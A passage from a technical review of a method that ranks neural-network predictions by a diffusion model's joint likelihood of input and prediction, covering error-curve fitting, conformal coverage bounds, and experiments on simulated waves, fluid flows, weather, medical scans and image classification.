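
Distance to the training data can't explain the difficulty. With about 2,500 samples in the positive half, the nearest one is typically 0.0002 away, and copying its answer would give an average error of about 0.01. The network instead predicted values near zero, for an average error of about 0.64. The nearest-sample argument doesn't apply here because it depends on the network fitting its training samples, which this one didn't do.

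### Frequency and density together

Raonić and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of capacity, but slow learning is another possible cause. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, studied how long a network takes to learn a sine curve. Their theory describes very wide networks, which learn an answer as a sum of fixed patterns. Each training step removes a constant fraction of the remaining error in each pattern, and that fraction is proportional to a number λ. For inputs on a circle, the patterns f satisfy

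$$f''(x)=-\frac{p(x)}{\pi\lambda}\,f(x)$$

Where the density p is constant, the solution is a sine curve whose frequency κ satisfies κ² = p/(πλ). The number of training steps is proportional to 1/λ, and therefore to κ²/p.

Basri and colleagues tested the formula on a circle with three regions whose densities were in the ratio 1:2:4. The sparsest region took 3.89 times as long to learn as the densest, close to the predicted 4. On the surface of a sphere, a fourfold difference in density changed the learning time by a factor of only 2.99, which they attributed to sampling. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) extends the theory to more general nonuniform data, again for two-layer networks.

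The formula applies to both toy problems. According to it, a region with a tenth of the density needs ten times as much training, and a pattern with fifty times the frequency needs 2,500 times as much. The network in the second problem trained for 500 passes through the data. If it needed even one pass to learn the slow half, it would have needed 2,500 to learn the fast half. However, the toy network was small, so the theory may not apply to it closely, and the experiment can't show whether more training or a larger network would have solved the problem.

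High density can also do harm when the labels are noisy. In one case from Basri and colleagues, the network needed 40 passes to learn a slowly varying curve where data were sparse, and by then it had also fitted most of the fast variation where data were dense. If that fast variation is noise, stopping early enough to avoid it leaves the sparse region half learned, and training longer makes the network fit the noise in the dense region.

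### What the prediction adds

The input density gives p in the formula κ²/p but no information about κ. In the second toy problem, the other part of the certificate made up for this. The samples Raonić and colleagues drew from their density model lay along the curve on the slow side but filled the whole rectangle between −1 and 1 on the fast side. The density model had not resolved the fast oscillation either, so it spread the probability over all possible answers.

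This lowers the score of any single answer. If answers on the fast side follow the overall distribution of a sine curve's values, an answer near zero has a conditional density of about 0.32. If the model spreads answers on the slow side around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, an answer on the curve has a density of about 8. The joint log-likelihood is then 3.2 lower on the fast side, even though the inputs are equally common.

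But the certificate can't rank the samples within the fast half. A prediction of zero gets about the same score at every input there, while its error ranges from 0, where the curve crosses zero, to 1 at the peaks. For about 6% of these inputs, the error is below 0.1.

A sharper density model could pick out individual mistakes. An exact formula fixes the answer for each wave, so the true distribution gives no probability to a wrong prediction, however small the mistake. Such data have no joint density, so the model has to blur them slightly to produce one. If it blurs a single output value by 0.01, a prediction that misses by 0.1 has a log-likelihood lower by 50. The derivation does not use this effect, because it treats the difference between the true answer and the prediction as a small correction.

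Noise in the answers can lower the certificate even when the prediction is as good as possible. If the recorded answers scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.01, the conditional density at a perfect prediction is about 40. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the density is about 4, which lowers the log-likelihood by 2.3. In the toy problem with rare inputs, an equal drop in log p(x) came with much larger errors.

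## How the likelihood, the error curve and the bounds are fitted

Since the derivation doesn't establish how error depends on likelihood, Raonić and colleagues measure the relation on a small number of samples with known answers. The complete procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the task model, the network whose errors are in question, to predict the output y from the input x.
2. Train a density model, a second network, on the same pairs of inputs and outputs.
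3. Take 64 samples from the training distribution. For each one, compute the task model's prediction, its error, and its joint log-likelihood, which serves as the certificate.
4. Fit a curve that converts a certificate into an estimated error, and put a band around the curve.
5. For any new input, compute the prediction and the certificate, and read the estimated error off the curve.

Once both networks are trained, only the 64 fitting samples need true answers. An engineer with 10,000 designs would run the slow solver 64 times to fit the curve. After that, she would run it only on the designs she decides to check.

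### Two networks trained on the same pairs

For the waves, the task model is a convolutional neural operator. A neural operator is a network that turns one field into another, here the wave at time 0 into the wave at time 5. Raonić and colleagues gave it 21.8 million parameters and trained it for 100 passes through the 1,000 training waves. Their density model is a diffusion model of about the same size, which they trained for 500 passes.

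A diffusion model learns by removing noise. In each training step, the researchers add random noise to both fields of a pair and adjust the network to recover the original pair more closely. The noise strength varies between steps. When both fields are noisy, the network does better if it has learned which later states go with which initial states, so it has to learn the joint distribution of inputs and outputs.

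Training the density model does not use the task model's predictions, so one density model can serve several task models. But the task models' certificates are not on a common scale. In one comparison, a network with higher certificates than two others also had larger errors. Replacing the task model therefore requires fitting the error curve again.

### From a denoiser to a log-likelihood

Let z stand for the pair (x, y), and let p_t be the density of such pairs after noise has been building up for a time t. The score, s, is the gradient of log p_t. It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. A denoiser gives the score almost for free, because removing noise from a sample moves it towards regions where the data are denser. If D(z) is the denoiser's best guess at the original pair and τ is the standard deviation of the noise, then

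$$s(z,t)=\frac{D(z)-z}{\tau^2}$$

The probability-flow equation uses the score to carry a sample smoothly from the data to pure noise:

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=-\tfrac12\,\sigma_t^2\,s(z,t)$$

Here σ_t² is the rate at which the variance of the noise grows. The minus sign moves samples away from dense regions, so the data spread out until, at time T, they very nearly follow a Gaussian distribution, whose density has a simple formula. The equation contains no randomness, so each sample follows a single path, and the equation can also be run backwards in time.

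The flow is therefore a reversible change of variables, like the switch from the side of a cube to its volume. The density falls wherever the flow stretches space. Adding up the stretching along a sample's path gives the density at its starting point:

$$\log p_0(z(0))=\log p_T(z(T))-\int_0^T\tfrac12\,\sigma_t^2\,(\nabla\cdot s)\,dt$$

The divergence of the score, ∇·s, is negative where the flow moves neighbouring samples apart, in which case the integral adds to the log-likelihood.

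For example, suppose the data are single numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and noise is added until the standard deviation is 10. The flow stretches everything by a factor of 100, so a sample at 0.1 moves to 10. The log-density of the noised distribution at 10 is −3.72. Adding ln 100, or 4.61, for the stretching gives 0.88, which is the logarithm of 2.42, the density of the original distribution at 0.1.

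In this example, the stretching is the same everywhere. With real data it varies, so a solver has to follow each sample's path separately and calculate the divergence along it. The divergence is a sum with one term for every value in z. Each term is the rate at which one component of the score changes with the corresponding value in z. A pair of humidity maps on a 128 × 128 grid has 32,768 values, so calculating every term would take far too long.

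A random estimate avoids this. Let J be the matrix of all the derivatives of the score, so that the divergence is the sum of its diagonal. Draw a vector v whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, and compute v·(Jv). The off-diagonal terms cancel on average, because two random signs agree as often as they differ. Take, for example,

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-3&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

with divergence −5. The vector (1, 1) gives −3 and the vector (1, −1) gives −7, which average to −5. Software can compute Jv directly without building the whole matrix, so each random vector costs only about as much as another pass through the network.

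Raonić and colleagues average over 32 random draws and cover the whole path in a single solver step, which evaluates the score four times. This takes 0.21 seconds per sample on one graphics card, or about 35 minutes for 10,000 designs. With two draws, they got almost the same results in a tenth of the time. A single step can't follow a strongly curved path closely, so it is safer to use the certificate to compare samples than to treat it as an accurate log-likelihood.

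For the fluid flows, the certificate is the average of two such estimates, one for each way the task model can predict the final state. The model can predict it directly or in seven shorter steps, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. The researchers measure the error of the stepwise prediction but average both certificates because they trained the model to predict directly, so a poor direct prediction is a warning sign even if the stepwise one looks plausible.

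The path contains more information than the likelihood. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) uses the same kind of flow for proteins with a small molecule attached. To counter the bias that complexity introduces into density estimates, it supplements the likelihood with eighteen geometric features of each path. Raonić and colleagues also try certificates based on the curvature of the path and the size of the score along it.

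### The error curve and its band

The error curve has three parameters, a, b and c:

$$\text{estimated error}=a\,e^{-b\,s}+c$$

where s now stands for the certificate. The parameter b sets how quickly the estimated error falls as the certificate rises, a sets the scale, and c is a floor that the estimate approaches for very high certificates. The exponential shape comes from the heuristic derivation, which would give b = 1 and c = 0. Fitting b and c to data drops both of these predictions and keeps only the general shape.

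The fitted slopes turn out to be far from 1. For the wave with K = 28 and a certificate of 19.78, the curve gives an error of 0.10 ± 0.02, and the true error is 0.097. For the wave with K = 31 and a certificate of 16.12, it gives 0.21 ± 0.02, and the true error is 0.227. If c were zero, these two estimates would imply b ≈ 0.2. (This curve came from 64 samples of the wider test recipe. For the study of hard samples within the training distribution, the researchers fitted another curve to 64 samples from that distribution.)

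The ± figure is the width of the error band on either side of the curve. Raonić and colleagues set it to the 75th percentile of the absolute differences between the true error and the curve over the 64 samples. The width is the same at every certificate value. With the 95th percentile, nearly all samples fall inside the band, but it is much wider.

They don't say how to pick out the hardest samples from this fit, but the steps are simple. The engineer computes a certificate for each of her 10,000 designs, converts it to an estimated error and sorts the designs from highest error to lowest. Because the estimated error only falls as the certificate rises, this order is the same as sorting by certificate from lowest to highest. She needs the curve only to decide how far down the list to go. If she can tolerate an error of 0.12, she runs the solver on every design with an estimate above 0.12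 or, more cautiously, on every design where the upper edge of the band is above 0.12.

The curve is least reliable for the designs at the top of her list. The 500 designs she might check first are the lowest 5% by certificate, and only about three of the 64 fitting samples fall in that range. The 64 may well include none of the worst 1% by error, in which case the estimates for the most suspicious designs are extrapolated from easier ones.

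### Had the networks already seen the 64 samples?

It is unclear from the paper whether the 64 samples were in the training set. They are described as "64 training samples" in the main text and as samples from the training distribution in an appendix. The explanation of the thresholds refers to both the training distribution and a subset of the training set.

The difference matters because a network usually makes smaller errors on samples it has trained on. The task model has more than 20 million parameters and trained on only 1,000 waves, so it could have memorised much about each one. If its errors on those waves were half as large as on new ones, a curve fitted to them would tend to be too low.

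The density model may also have memorised the training pairs, which would give them higher certificates than new pairs. This would shift the fitted points to the right and counteract the drop in the curve, so the net bias could go either way. It would also set the boundary between in and out of distribution too high, so more new samples would be wrongly classed as out of distribution.

Using 64 new samples removes the problem. This takes almost no work for the waves, because the recipe can produce any number of samples and the exact formula gives the answers. For fluid flows, it requires 64 solver runs, which is few compared with the thousands of simulated flows in the training set.

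### Two thresholds

Raonić and colleagues use the same fitting samples to set two thresholds. The first, already described, is 1.5 standard deviations below the median certificate, and they label every sample below it as out-of-distribution. For the waves, they call samples between this threshold and the second, 3 standard deviations below the median, "critical".

The second threshold, on the error, is the 95th percentile of the errors on the fitting samples. Errors above it count as large. With 64 samples, only about four errors lie above the threshold, so its position depends heavily on a few draws. The researchers use it to score the method on test samples with known answers. Users don't need it to apply the method, and the researchers note that users can replace it with their own tolerance.

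The thresholds divide the test samples into four groups. The worst case is a high certificate with a large error, because the user trusts a bad prediction. A low certificate with a small error is only a false alarm. A low certificate with a large error counts as a success, whether or not the sample belongs to the training distribution. The scoring therefore measures how well the certificate detects large errors, but gives little information about how well it separates samples inside the training distribution from those outside it.

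About 7% of true members fall below the certificate threshold if their certificates follow a bell curve, but the share depends on which samples are used to set the threshold. With 64 samples, random variation in the median and standard deviation can move the share between roughly 4% and 10%. Raonić and colleagues used 32 samples in their main wave experiment, so the share varies more there. With only four samples, they found that the boundary labelled many test samples as out-of-distribution.

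The rejected members are likely to include many of the hardest. If certificates and errors were jointly normal with a correlation of −0.8, about 83% of the hardest 1% would fall below the threshold. With a correlation of −0.5, 42% would. An engineer looking for hard in-distribution samples should therefore keep every sample she knows to come from the training distribution, including those below the threshold, and use the certificate only to rank them, not to test membership.

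### A worked curve for fluid flows

Raonić and colleagues report enough numbers for one of their fluid experiments to reconstruct the curve. They trained the task model on a mixture of sines, Gaussian vortices and shear layers, then tested it on these three families of flows and three others. The curve comes from 66 test samples, 11 from each family, so it describes a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar flows. For one randomly chosen sample per family, they give the certificate, the estimated error and the true error. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

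| Family of flows | Certificate | Estimated error | True error | Deviation | Deviation as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownian | 5.59 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 25% |
| Piecewise-constant vorticity | 5.51 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 17% |
| Shear layer | 5.48 | 0.027 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 30% |
| Gaussian vortices | 5.47 | 0.029 | 0.037 | 0.008 | 28% |
| Moderate sines | 5.26 | 0.097 | 0.078 | 0.019 | 20% |
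| Sines | 4.99 | 0.578 | 0.451 | 0.127 | 22% |

To recover the parameters, try a floor of c = 0.008 and subtract it from the estimates. Between certificates of 4.99 and 5.26, the remainder falls from 0.570 to 0.089, a factor of 6.4. The logarithm of 6.4 is 1.86, and dividing it by the difference of 0.27 gives b ≈ 6.9. The curve is then

$$\text{estimated error}\approx 0.57\,e^{-6.9\,(s-4.99)}+0.008$$

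which reproduces all six estimates to within about 0.001. The part above the floor halves each time the certificate rises by 0.1. Small differences in the certificate therefore matter a great deal at the low end, where the same 0.1 can add several tenths to the estimated error.

Sorting the samples by certificate also sorts them by true error, except that the shear layer and the piecewise-constant flow, whose errors differ by only 0.001, are swapped. The two highest certificates belong to families that the network never trained on. In this example, the certificate tracks difficulty better than it tracks membership, as a search for hard samples requires. But most of the order comes from differences between families, and six samples are too few to show whether the certificate ranks flows correctly within one family.

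The band does less well. Its half-width is 0.022 everywhere. The band for each of the first four samples contains the true errors of all four, so it doesn't distinguish them. For the sines sample, the band runs from 0.556 to 0.600, but the true error is 0.451, almost six half-widths from the band's center.

A band set at the 75th percentile of all 66 fitting samples can leave about 16 of them outside. The sines family contributed 11 of the 66, so the band could miss every sines sample and still contain three quarters of the total.

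As a share of the estimated error, the deviations are much more even, ranging from 17% to 30%. A band of ±30% of the estimate would have covered all six samples, at about ±0.005 for the easiest and ±0.17 for the hardest. Because the 30% was chosen after seeing the answers, this coverage isn't evidence that the band would work for new flows, but the pattern suggests that the band should widen as the estimated error grows.

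### What the band guarantees

Suppose the engineer fixes the curve beforehand and then measures the deviations on 64 new samples. Will the deviation of the next sample be smaller than, say, the 49th smallest of the 64? If all 65 samples come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 65 places in the order. It takes one of the first 49 with probability

$$\frac{49}{65}=75.4\%$$

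This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, the quality of the task model or the distribution of the errors. Hult, Zachariah and Stoica (2022), in *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation*, prove the general rule that a new loss is at or below the kth smallest of n losses with probability k/(n + 1). The rule requires the samples to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed collection.

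An ordinary 75th percentile of 64 deviations usually falls between the 48th and the 49th, so its coverage is slightly lower, at about 74%. The rule also limits the coverage possible with a small sample. The largest of 64 deviations covers a new one with probability 64/65, or 98.5%. A band with 99% coverage needs at least 99 samples.

Hult and colleagues show how much such a limit can differ from an average. They fitted a model of Californian house prices and measured its errors on 150 city blocks outside its training data. The mean error was about $35,000, while the limit that a new error would stay under with 90% probability was close to $80,000.

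The 75.4% is an average over possible sets of 64 samples. An engineer has only one set, and the share of future samples her band covers depends on which 64 she drew. For independent samples with continuous errors, this share follows a beta distribution with parameters 49 and 16. The share has a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points and lies roughly between 64% and 85% for 95% of such sets.

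To be 95% confident of covering at least three quarters of future samples, she needs a wider band. She should use the 55th smallest deviation, according to Hult and colleagues' formula for a very large number of future samples. That band covers 84.6% of future samples on average, which leaves room for an unlucky draw.

This guarantee doesn't apply to Raonić and colleagues' band, because they fit the curve and set the band on the same 64 samples. Fitting pulls the curve towards those samples, so their deviations from it are smaller than those of new samples, and the 64 samples and a new one are no longer exchangeable. The average loss of coverage is probably small. In an ordinary regression with three parameters, 64 samples and bell-shaped noise, coverage would drop from 75% to about 73%. The drop is likely to be greater at low certificates, where two or three samples can strongly affect the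 fit and make the curve look more accurate than it is. If the networks had also trained on the 64 samples, coverage could drop much more.

### Coverage among the hardest samples

Even a valid band guarantees only average coverage, which statisticians call marginal coverage. If a band covers 75% of the distribution, the uncovered 25% can be anywhere and could include all 100 bad designs among the engineer's 10,000.

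In general, if a group makes up a share q of the distribution, the band can miss at most a fraction

$$\frac{1-\text{coverage}}{q}$$

of that group. For the hardest 1% and a coverage of 75%, this gives 25, which is no limit at all. To be sure of covering at least 90% of the hardest 1%, the engineer would need an overall coverage of 99.9%, and therefore at least 999 samples with known answers. That is no longer a cheap alternative to random testing.

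With the same number of solver runs, she can get a guarantee for the samples she cares about, the ones that look hard. Say she decides in advance to nominate every design with a certificate below 18. She computes certificates for many new inputs, which doesn't require the solver, and then runs the solver on 64 chosen at random from those below 18. The nominated designs and these 64 samples are exchangeable, so the 49th smallest deviation covers 75.4% of the nominated designs on average.

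Nothing similar works for the samples that really are the hardest, because identifying them requires the true answers. They are also the most likely to fall outside a band, since among designs with the same certificate, the ones above the band are those with the largest errors. Coverage among them can therefore be well below 75% even if it is exactly 75% at every certificate value.

### Conformal prediction and better bands

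Conformal prediction turns a rank argument like the one above into a set or interval with guaranteed coverage. In split conformal prediction, the user fits the model on one group of samples and uses another to set the width of the interval. Raonić and colleagues mention conformal methods as a possible refinement of their certificate threshold but don't use them.

The simplest way to fix their band is to split the 64 samples in this way. With 32 samples for the curve and 32 for the band, the engineer would use the 25th smallest deviation, which gives an average coverage of 25/33, or 75.8%. Coverage varies more with fewer samples, so its standard deviation is 7.3 points instead of 5.3. If the engineer can run the solver another 64 times, it is better to use all 64 original samples for the curve and set the band on the new ones.

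Splitting restores the guarantee, but the band still has a constant width. To let the width vary, she can divide each deviation by the estimated error before ranking. If the 49th smallest ratio is 0.3, the band is ±30% of the estimated error. The coverage is still 75.4% on average, because the rank argument works for any quantity computed in the same way for every sample. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) develops this idea for entire fields by calibrating the ratio of actual to estimated error. Its experiments on flow through porous ground and the Navier–Stokes equations support the coverage guarantee.

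An engineer screening for failures may also prefer an upper limit to a two-sided band. In five of the six fluid samples, the true error was below the estimate, and such misses do no harm. She can rank the 64 signed ratios of true error to estimated error and use, for example, the 62nd smallest. A new sample's error then has a 95.4% probability of staying below that multiple of its estimate.

Conformalised quantile regression learns the shape of the limit from data. The user fits a curve for a high percentile of the error at each certificate value, such as the 95th, instead of one for the typical error. On separate samples, she measures how far each error lies above or below that curve, then shifts the curve by the difference at the appropriate rank. The limit can then rise steeply at low certificates if errors vary more there. But the 95th percentile at low certificates is hard to learn from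 the three or so fitting samples in that range, and the guarantee still holds only on average over the whole distribution.

*Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models* (2025) applies conformal prediction to neural operators that replace solvers. It returns a set of possible fields around the predicted one, guaranteed at a stated confidence level. It argues that such a set commits the user to less than a full probability distribution while still providing a guarantee, which many earlier methods for these networks don't attempt to give.

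A field has a value at every point in space, but a computer stores its values only on a grid. *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (2025) extends the split method to fields and models how the prediction set's size depends on the grid's resolution. Carrying a guarantee from the grid to the continuous field requires an extra assumption. According to *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators*, one 2025 extension of the split method assumes that converting fields to grid values neither shrinks nor magnifies the differences between them beyond fixed limits.

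The certificate method avoids this difficulty because it estimates a single number, the total error of the prediction, and the ordinary split method applies to that number directly. However, it doesn't tell the engineer where in the field the error lies.

All of these guarantees also require new samples to come from the same distribution as the calibration samples. This holds if an engineer draws both at random from a fixed recipe, but not if she optimises the new designs for a low predicted temperature, because the optimisation favours designs whose temperature the network underestimates. A band calibrated on random designs could then cover far fewer than 75% of the designs she chooses.

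## What the experiments on simulated physics, images and molecules found

Raonić and colleagues fitted an error curve within the training distribution in two experiments, one on waves and one on fluid flows. They present the results only as plots, without reporting coverage on new samples, the rank correlation between certificate and error, or the share of the hardest samples that the certificate would have found. Nearly all the numbers in their paper come from tests that mix familiar and unfamiliar data.

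### Error curves within two training distributions

The wave experiment uses 64 samples generated the same way as the 1,000 training waves. In the plot, the certificates range from about 17 to 23 and the errors from about 0.05 to 0.14. The fluid flows start with a vorticity, or local rate of spin, that is constant on each square of a 10 × 10 grid. The network trained on 5,000 simulations of such flows, and its plotted errors range from about 0.004 to 0.011.

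In both plots, the hardest samples have roughly three times the error of the easiest. Neither plot shows a network that is accurate on almost all samples but fails badly on a few, so we can't tell from them whether the certificate would find those few.

For the waves, the researchers drew the error band at the 65th, 75th, 85th and 95th percentiles of the deviations. By definition, these bands contain about 42, 48, 54 and 61 of the 64 fitting samples. They write that at the 75th percentile "the vast majority of samples lie within the bounds", but this isn't evidence for the certificate, because bands fitted to randomly shuffled certificates would contain just as many samples, even though the fitted curve would be nearly flat. A good certificate makes the band narrower than a band around a flat line, and the paper doesn't include that comparison.

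A more useful test would compute certificates for 10,000 new waves and count how many of the 100 largest errors are among the 500 lowest certificates. It would be easy to run because the exact formula gives every true answer. The count would depend heavily on how strongly certificates and errors are correlated. If they were jointly normal with a correlation of −0.8, about 77 of the 100 would be among the 500, compared with about 36 at a correlation of −0.5 and about five if the 500 waves were picked at random.

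### How the wider tests count errors

In the wider tests, Raonić and colleagues use "false positive" for a large error with a high certificate, which most people would call a missed failure. They use "false negative" for a false alarm.

Their "false positive rate" is also unusual. For the waves, they report an accuracy of 0.855, a false positive rate of 0.040 and a false negative rate of 0.105, which add up to 1. The same is true for 11 of the 12 threshold settings, and the twelfth adds up to 0.95, probably because of a misprint. The rates are therefore shares of all test samples, so a false positive rate of 0.040 means that missed failures made up 4% of all waves, not 4% of the failures.

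An engineer would rather know what share of the failures she will miss. The paper reports a third figure, "FDR", without defining it. FDR usually stands for false discovery rate, which is the number of false positives divided by the number of all positives. Under the paper's labels, true and false positives both have large errors, so this formula gives the share of large errors that the certificate missed. The figures for the diffusion-based certificates fit this reading. In the test on mixed fluids, for example, they imply that a little over a third of the samples had large errors, which is close to the actual share, since two of the six equally common families of flows had large errors.

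On this reading, the certificate missed 12.6% of the large errors on waves. Raonić and colleagues interpret the figure differently. The FDR is on average about three times the false positive rate, which they take as a sign that a sample with a low likelihood can still have a small error. But if both figures count missed failures, the FDR is higher only because the same number of misses is divided by fewer samples.

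The conference version of the paper also gives the AUROC, which Raonić and colleagues did not include in the main results of their first version in September 2025. The AUROC here is the probability that a random sample with a large error has a lower certificate than a random sample with a small error. It depends on where the researchers draw the line between large and small errors, but not on the certificate threshold.

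### Results on five mixed test sets

The test sets for the simulated waves and flows come from broader recipes for generating data or from several families of flows. The humidity network learned to forecast 12 hours ahead over South America, and the researchers tested it there and over Australia, Africa and Asia. The brain-scan network learned to outline aggressive tumours in one type of scan. They tested it on new patients, less aggressive tumours, another type of scan and side-view slices. The last column of the table shows the best AUROC among four other certificates, which use the size or curvature of the diffusion path instead of the likelihood.

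| Test | AUROC | Accuracy | Missed failures, share of all samples | Missed failures, share of large errors | Best AUROC among path certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 0.936 | 0.855 | 4.0% | 12.6% | 0.946 |
| Flows, trained on piecewise-constant vorticity | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.999 |
| Flows, trained on a mixture | 0.992 | 0.947 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 0.918 |
| Humidity | 0.992 | 0.956 | 3.4% | 4.6% | 0.998 |
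| Brain scans | 0.808 | 0.743 | 7.7% | 25.3% | 0.808 |

The highest scores are the least informative about hard samples within a distribution. The network trained on piecewise-constant flows was accurate on those flows and on one other family, and inaccurate on the remaining four. A certificate can reach an AUROC close to 1 by separating the two families where the network is accurate from the other four, even if it orders the flows within each family at random. The humidity test has the same weakness, because errors were much larger over Africa and Asia than over South America.

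The wave test comes closer to measuring how well hard samples can be found inside the training distribution, since K and r vary smoothly and about a fifth of the test waves lie inside the training ranges. But much of the AUROC of 0.936 may come from the waves outside those ranges. The certificate's accuracy was 0.855, compared with about 0.68 for calling every error small, since roughly 68% of the test waves had small errors.

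Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed failures. In the wave test, a threshold one standard deviation below the median gave 1.9% missed failures and 15.4% false alarms. At 1.5 standard deviations below, the rates were 4.0% and 10.5%, and at two they were 6.9% and 6.6%. The lowest threshold was the most accurate of the three, but an engineer who fears missed failures would choose one of the other two.

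Raonić and colleagues also varied the number of samples that set the threshold. The threshold was too strict with four waves and became steadier with 8, 32 and 128. They show only one random draw at each size, so readers can't tell from the plots how much the threshold would vary between draws. A search that starts with the lowest certificates is unaffected, because moving the threshold doesn't change their order.

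The quality of the density model affects how the samples are ranked. For the first 150 of its 500 passes through the training waves, the median log-likelihood stayed near zero. It rose over the next 250 passes, then levelled off at the same time as the density model's validation loss. The link between certificate and error strengthened during training, and the plots after 400 and 500 passes look almost the same. A user can therefore use the validation loss to decide when to stop training, without knowing the task model's errors.

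### Comparison with other warning signs

Across the five tests, the likelihood averages an AUROC of 0.945, and the best path certificate averages 0.927. Nearly all of this difference comes from the mixed fluids. On the other four tests, the likelihood averages 0.934, and the best two path certificates average 0.931 and 0.929. Using a diffusion model of inputs and outputs together seems to matter more than which number one computes from it.

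Dropout offers a different kind of warning sign. It switches off random parts of the task model and measures how much the prediction changes from one pass to the next. Raonić and colleagues retrained their wave network with dropout and compared three methods on it:

| Method | Random draws | AUROC | Accuracy | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint likelihood | 2 | 0.955 | 0.869 | 0.020 |
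| Joint likelihood | 32 | 0.955 | 0.873 | 0.211 |
| Ordinary dropout | 2 | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.002 |
| Ordinary dropout | 32 | 0.526 | 0.407 | 0.028 |
| Rate-In | 2 | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.120 |
| Rate-In | 32 | 0.816 | 0.762 | 0.150 |

Rate-In refines dropout by adjusting the amount to each sample. The joint likelihood did clearly better than both dropout methods. Ordinary dropout's score fell almost to chance with more passes, which is odd because more passes should give a more precise measure of the variation between predictions. Either that variation carries little information about the error on this problem, or the method was not working as intended. The comparison leaves out ensembles, which measure the disagreement between several separately trained networks.

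Another competing method was a classifier trained to recognise samples with large errors, using true answers that the researchers computed for 112 test samples. Its accuracy was 0.545 on the waves and 0.424 on the mixed fluids. Calling every error small would have been more accurate, so beating this classifier is weak evidence for the certificate. In the tests with several families or regions, the classifier was also trained on examples from only half of them.

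The certificate worked with other kinds of task model but couldn't be used to tell which one was best. Raonić and colleagues kept the same density model of the waves and replaced the task model with three other networks. For each network, low certificates went with large errors, but the network with the highest certificates, C-FNO, had larger errors than the other two. A possible reason is that a density model may give smooth predictions higher certificates, whether or not they are correct. An engineer with two networks therefore can't rely on certificates to pick the better prediction for each design.

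### A hard family inside the training mixture

The mixed-fluid experiment contains the clearest example of a hard group within a training distribution. The network learned from 18,000 simulations of three families of flows: sines, Gaussian vortices and shear layers. Each sines flow starts as a sum of 100 modes. A mode's strength is inversely proportional to the square root of i + j, where i and j index the mode, so the finest mode is about a third as strong as the coarsest. The researchers used another family, moderate sines, only for testing. Its mode strengths are inversely proportional to i + j, so the finest mode is a tenth as strong as the coarsest, and the flow is less chaotic.

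Although the network had trained on sines, its errors on them stayed large (0.451 in the example used for the worked curve). Raonić and colleagues explain that the sines would need many more than 18,000 simulations. They note that the predictions may not look very inaccurate at first glance, so a person checking by eye might have accepted them.

The likelihood of the initial state alone does not reliably identify large errors here. A density model of initial states rated the sines as the most likely of all six families. Used as the certificate, this input likelihood had an accuracy of 0.404 and missed about half of the large errors. The four path certificates missed at least 97% of them when based on inputs alone. The joint likelihood had an accuracy of 0.947 and missed 2.4%.

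Since the inputs were so likely, the low joint likelihood must come from the certificate's other part, the probability of the prediction given the input. The density model may have spread its probability over many possible final states because the flow is chaotic, or the predictions may have lacked details that real final states have. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. The difference matters because a low likelihood would only mark the whole family as hard under the first explanation, but could identify individual bad predictions under the second.

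Because these errors were so large, Raonić and colleagues left the sines out when setting the two thresholds, then counted flagged sines as successful out-of-distribution detections. This choice affects the scores. Suppose the fitting samples had included the three training families in equal numbers, and the sines had the largest errors. The error threshold is the 95th percentile, so the 5% of samples above it would all be sines, about 15% of that family. The other 85% of sines would count as having small errors, and flagging them would count as a false alarm. The accuracy of 0.947 and the AUROC of 0.992 therefore depend on a definition of "large error" that leaves out one of the three training families.

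An engineer has good reason to prefer the researchers' threshold, because an error of 0.45 is large regardless of what the network was trained on. She needs the certificate to track how reliable the network is, as it did here, rather than whether a sample belongs to the training distribution.

The evidence still concerns a whole family of flows, and anyone who knew the training data contained three families could have found the problem by running the solver on a few flows from each. The certificate would be more useful if it could find a hard group that nobody had named, or the worst flows within the sines family, but the paper reports no figures for either.

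### Pictures with a label attached

In image classification, the density model has to process the predicted class, such as "cat", together with the picture. Raonić and colleagues add the class as a fourth channel alongside red, green and blue, and fill all 1,024 of its pixels with the class number. For a new picture, they instead draw each of these pixels at random according to the classifier's probabilities. If the classifier is 90% sure of "cat", roughly 100 pixels show other classes. An unsure classifier therefore produces a speckled channel, which lowers the joint likelihood.

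One experiment used CIFAR-10 with 90% of the truck pictures removed from the training set. Across the ten classes, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the certificate, and trucks had the lowest accuracy. The classifier also got fewer than 60% of cats right, and their certificates were low, even though cats were not rare in the training set. This suggests that the method can detect a class that is hard for reasons other than rarity.

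However, the speckles pass the classifier's confidence on to the certificate. The researchers don't report how well confidence alone predicts accuracy, so we don't know how much the density model adds. In one example, the classifier confidently misclassified a truck, but the image's likelihood was well below those of confident, correct predictions. The density model may therefore catch some mistakes that confidence alone would miss.

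The method failed when the researchers replaced the speckles in the fourth channel with a single value for the most probable class. They found no clear correlation between certificate and accuracy, and the most accurate class had the lowest likelihood. House numbers from SVHN generally had higher joint likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 pictures, although none of their predicted classes could be right, so adding the prediction to the likelihood did not by itself remove the likelihood paradox. The researchers suspect that the uniform channel, which is extremely simple, dominated the estimate along with the backgrounds of the pictures.

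The speckles only partly fixed this. House numbers no longer had higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 pictures, but the two datasets' likelihoods clearly overlapped. To separate them better, Raonić and colleagues kept only the CIFAR-10 pictures that the classifier got right with at least 90% confidence. A user without the true labels can't apply that filter, which also discards the hard CIFAR-10 pictures that someone looking for in-distribution failures wants to find.

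### Brain scans and empty predictions

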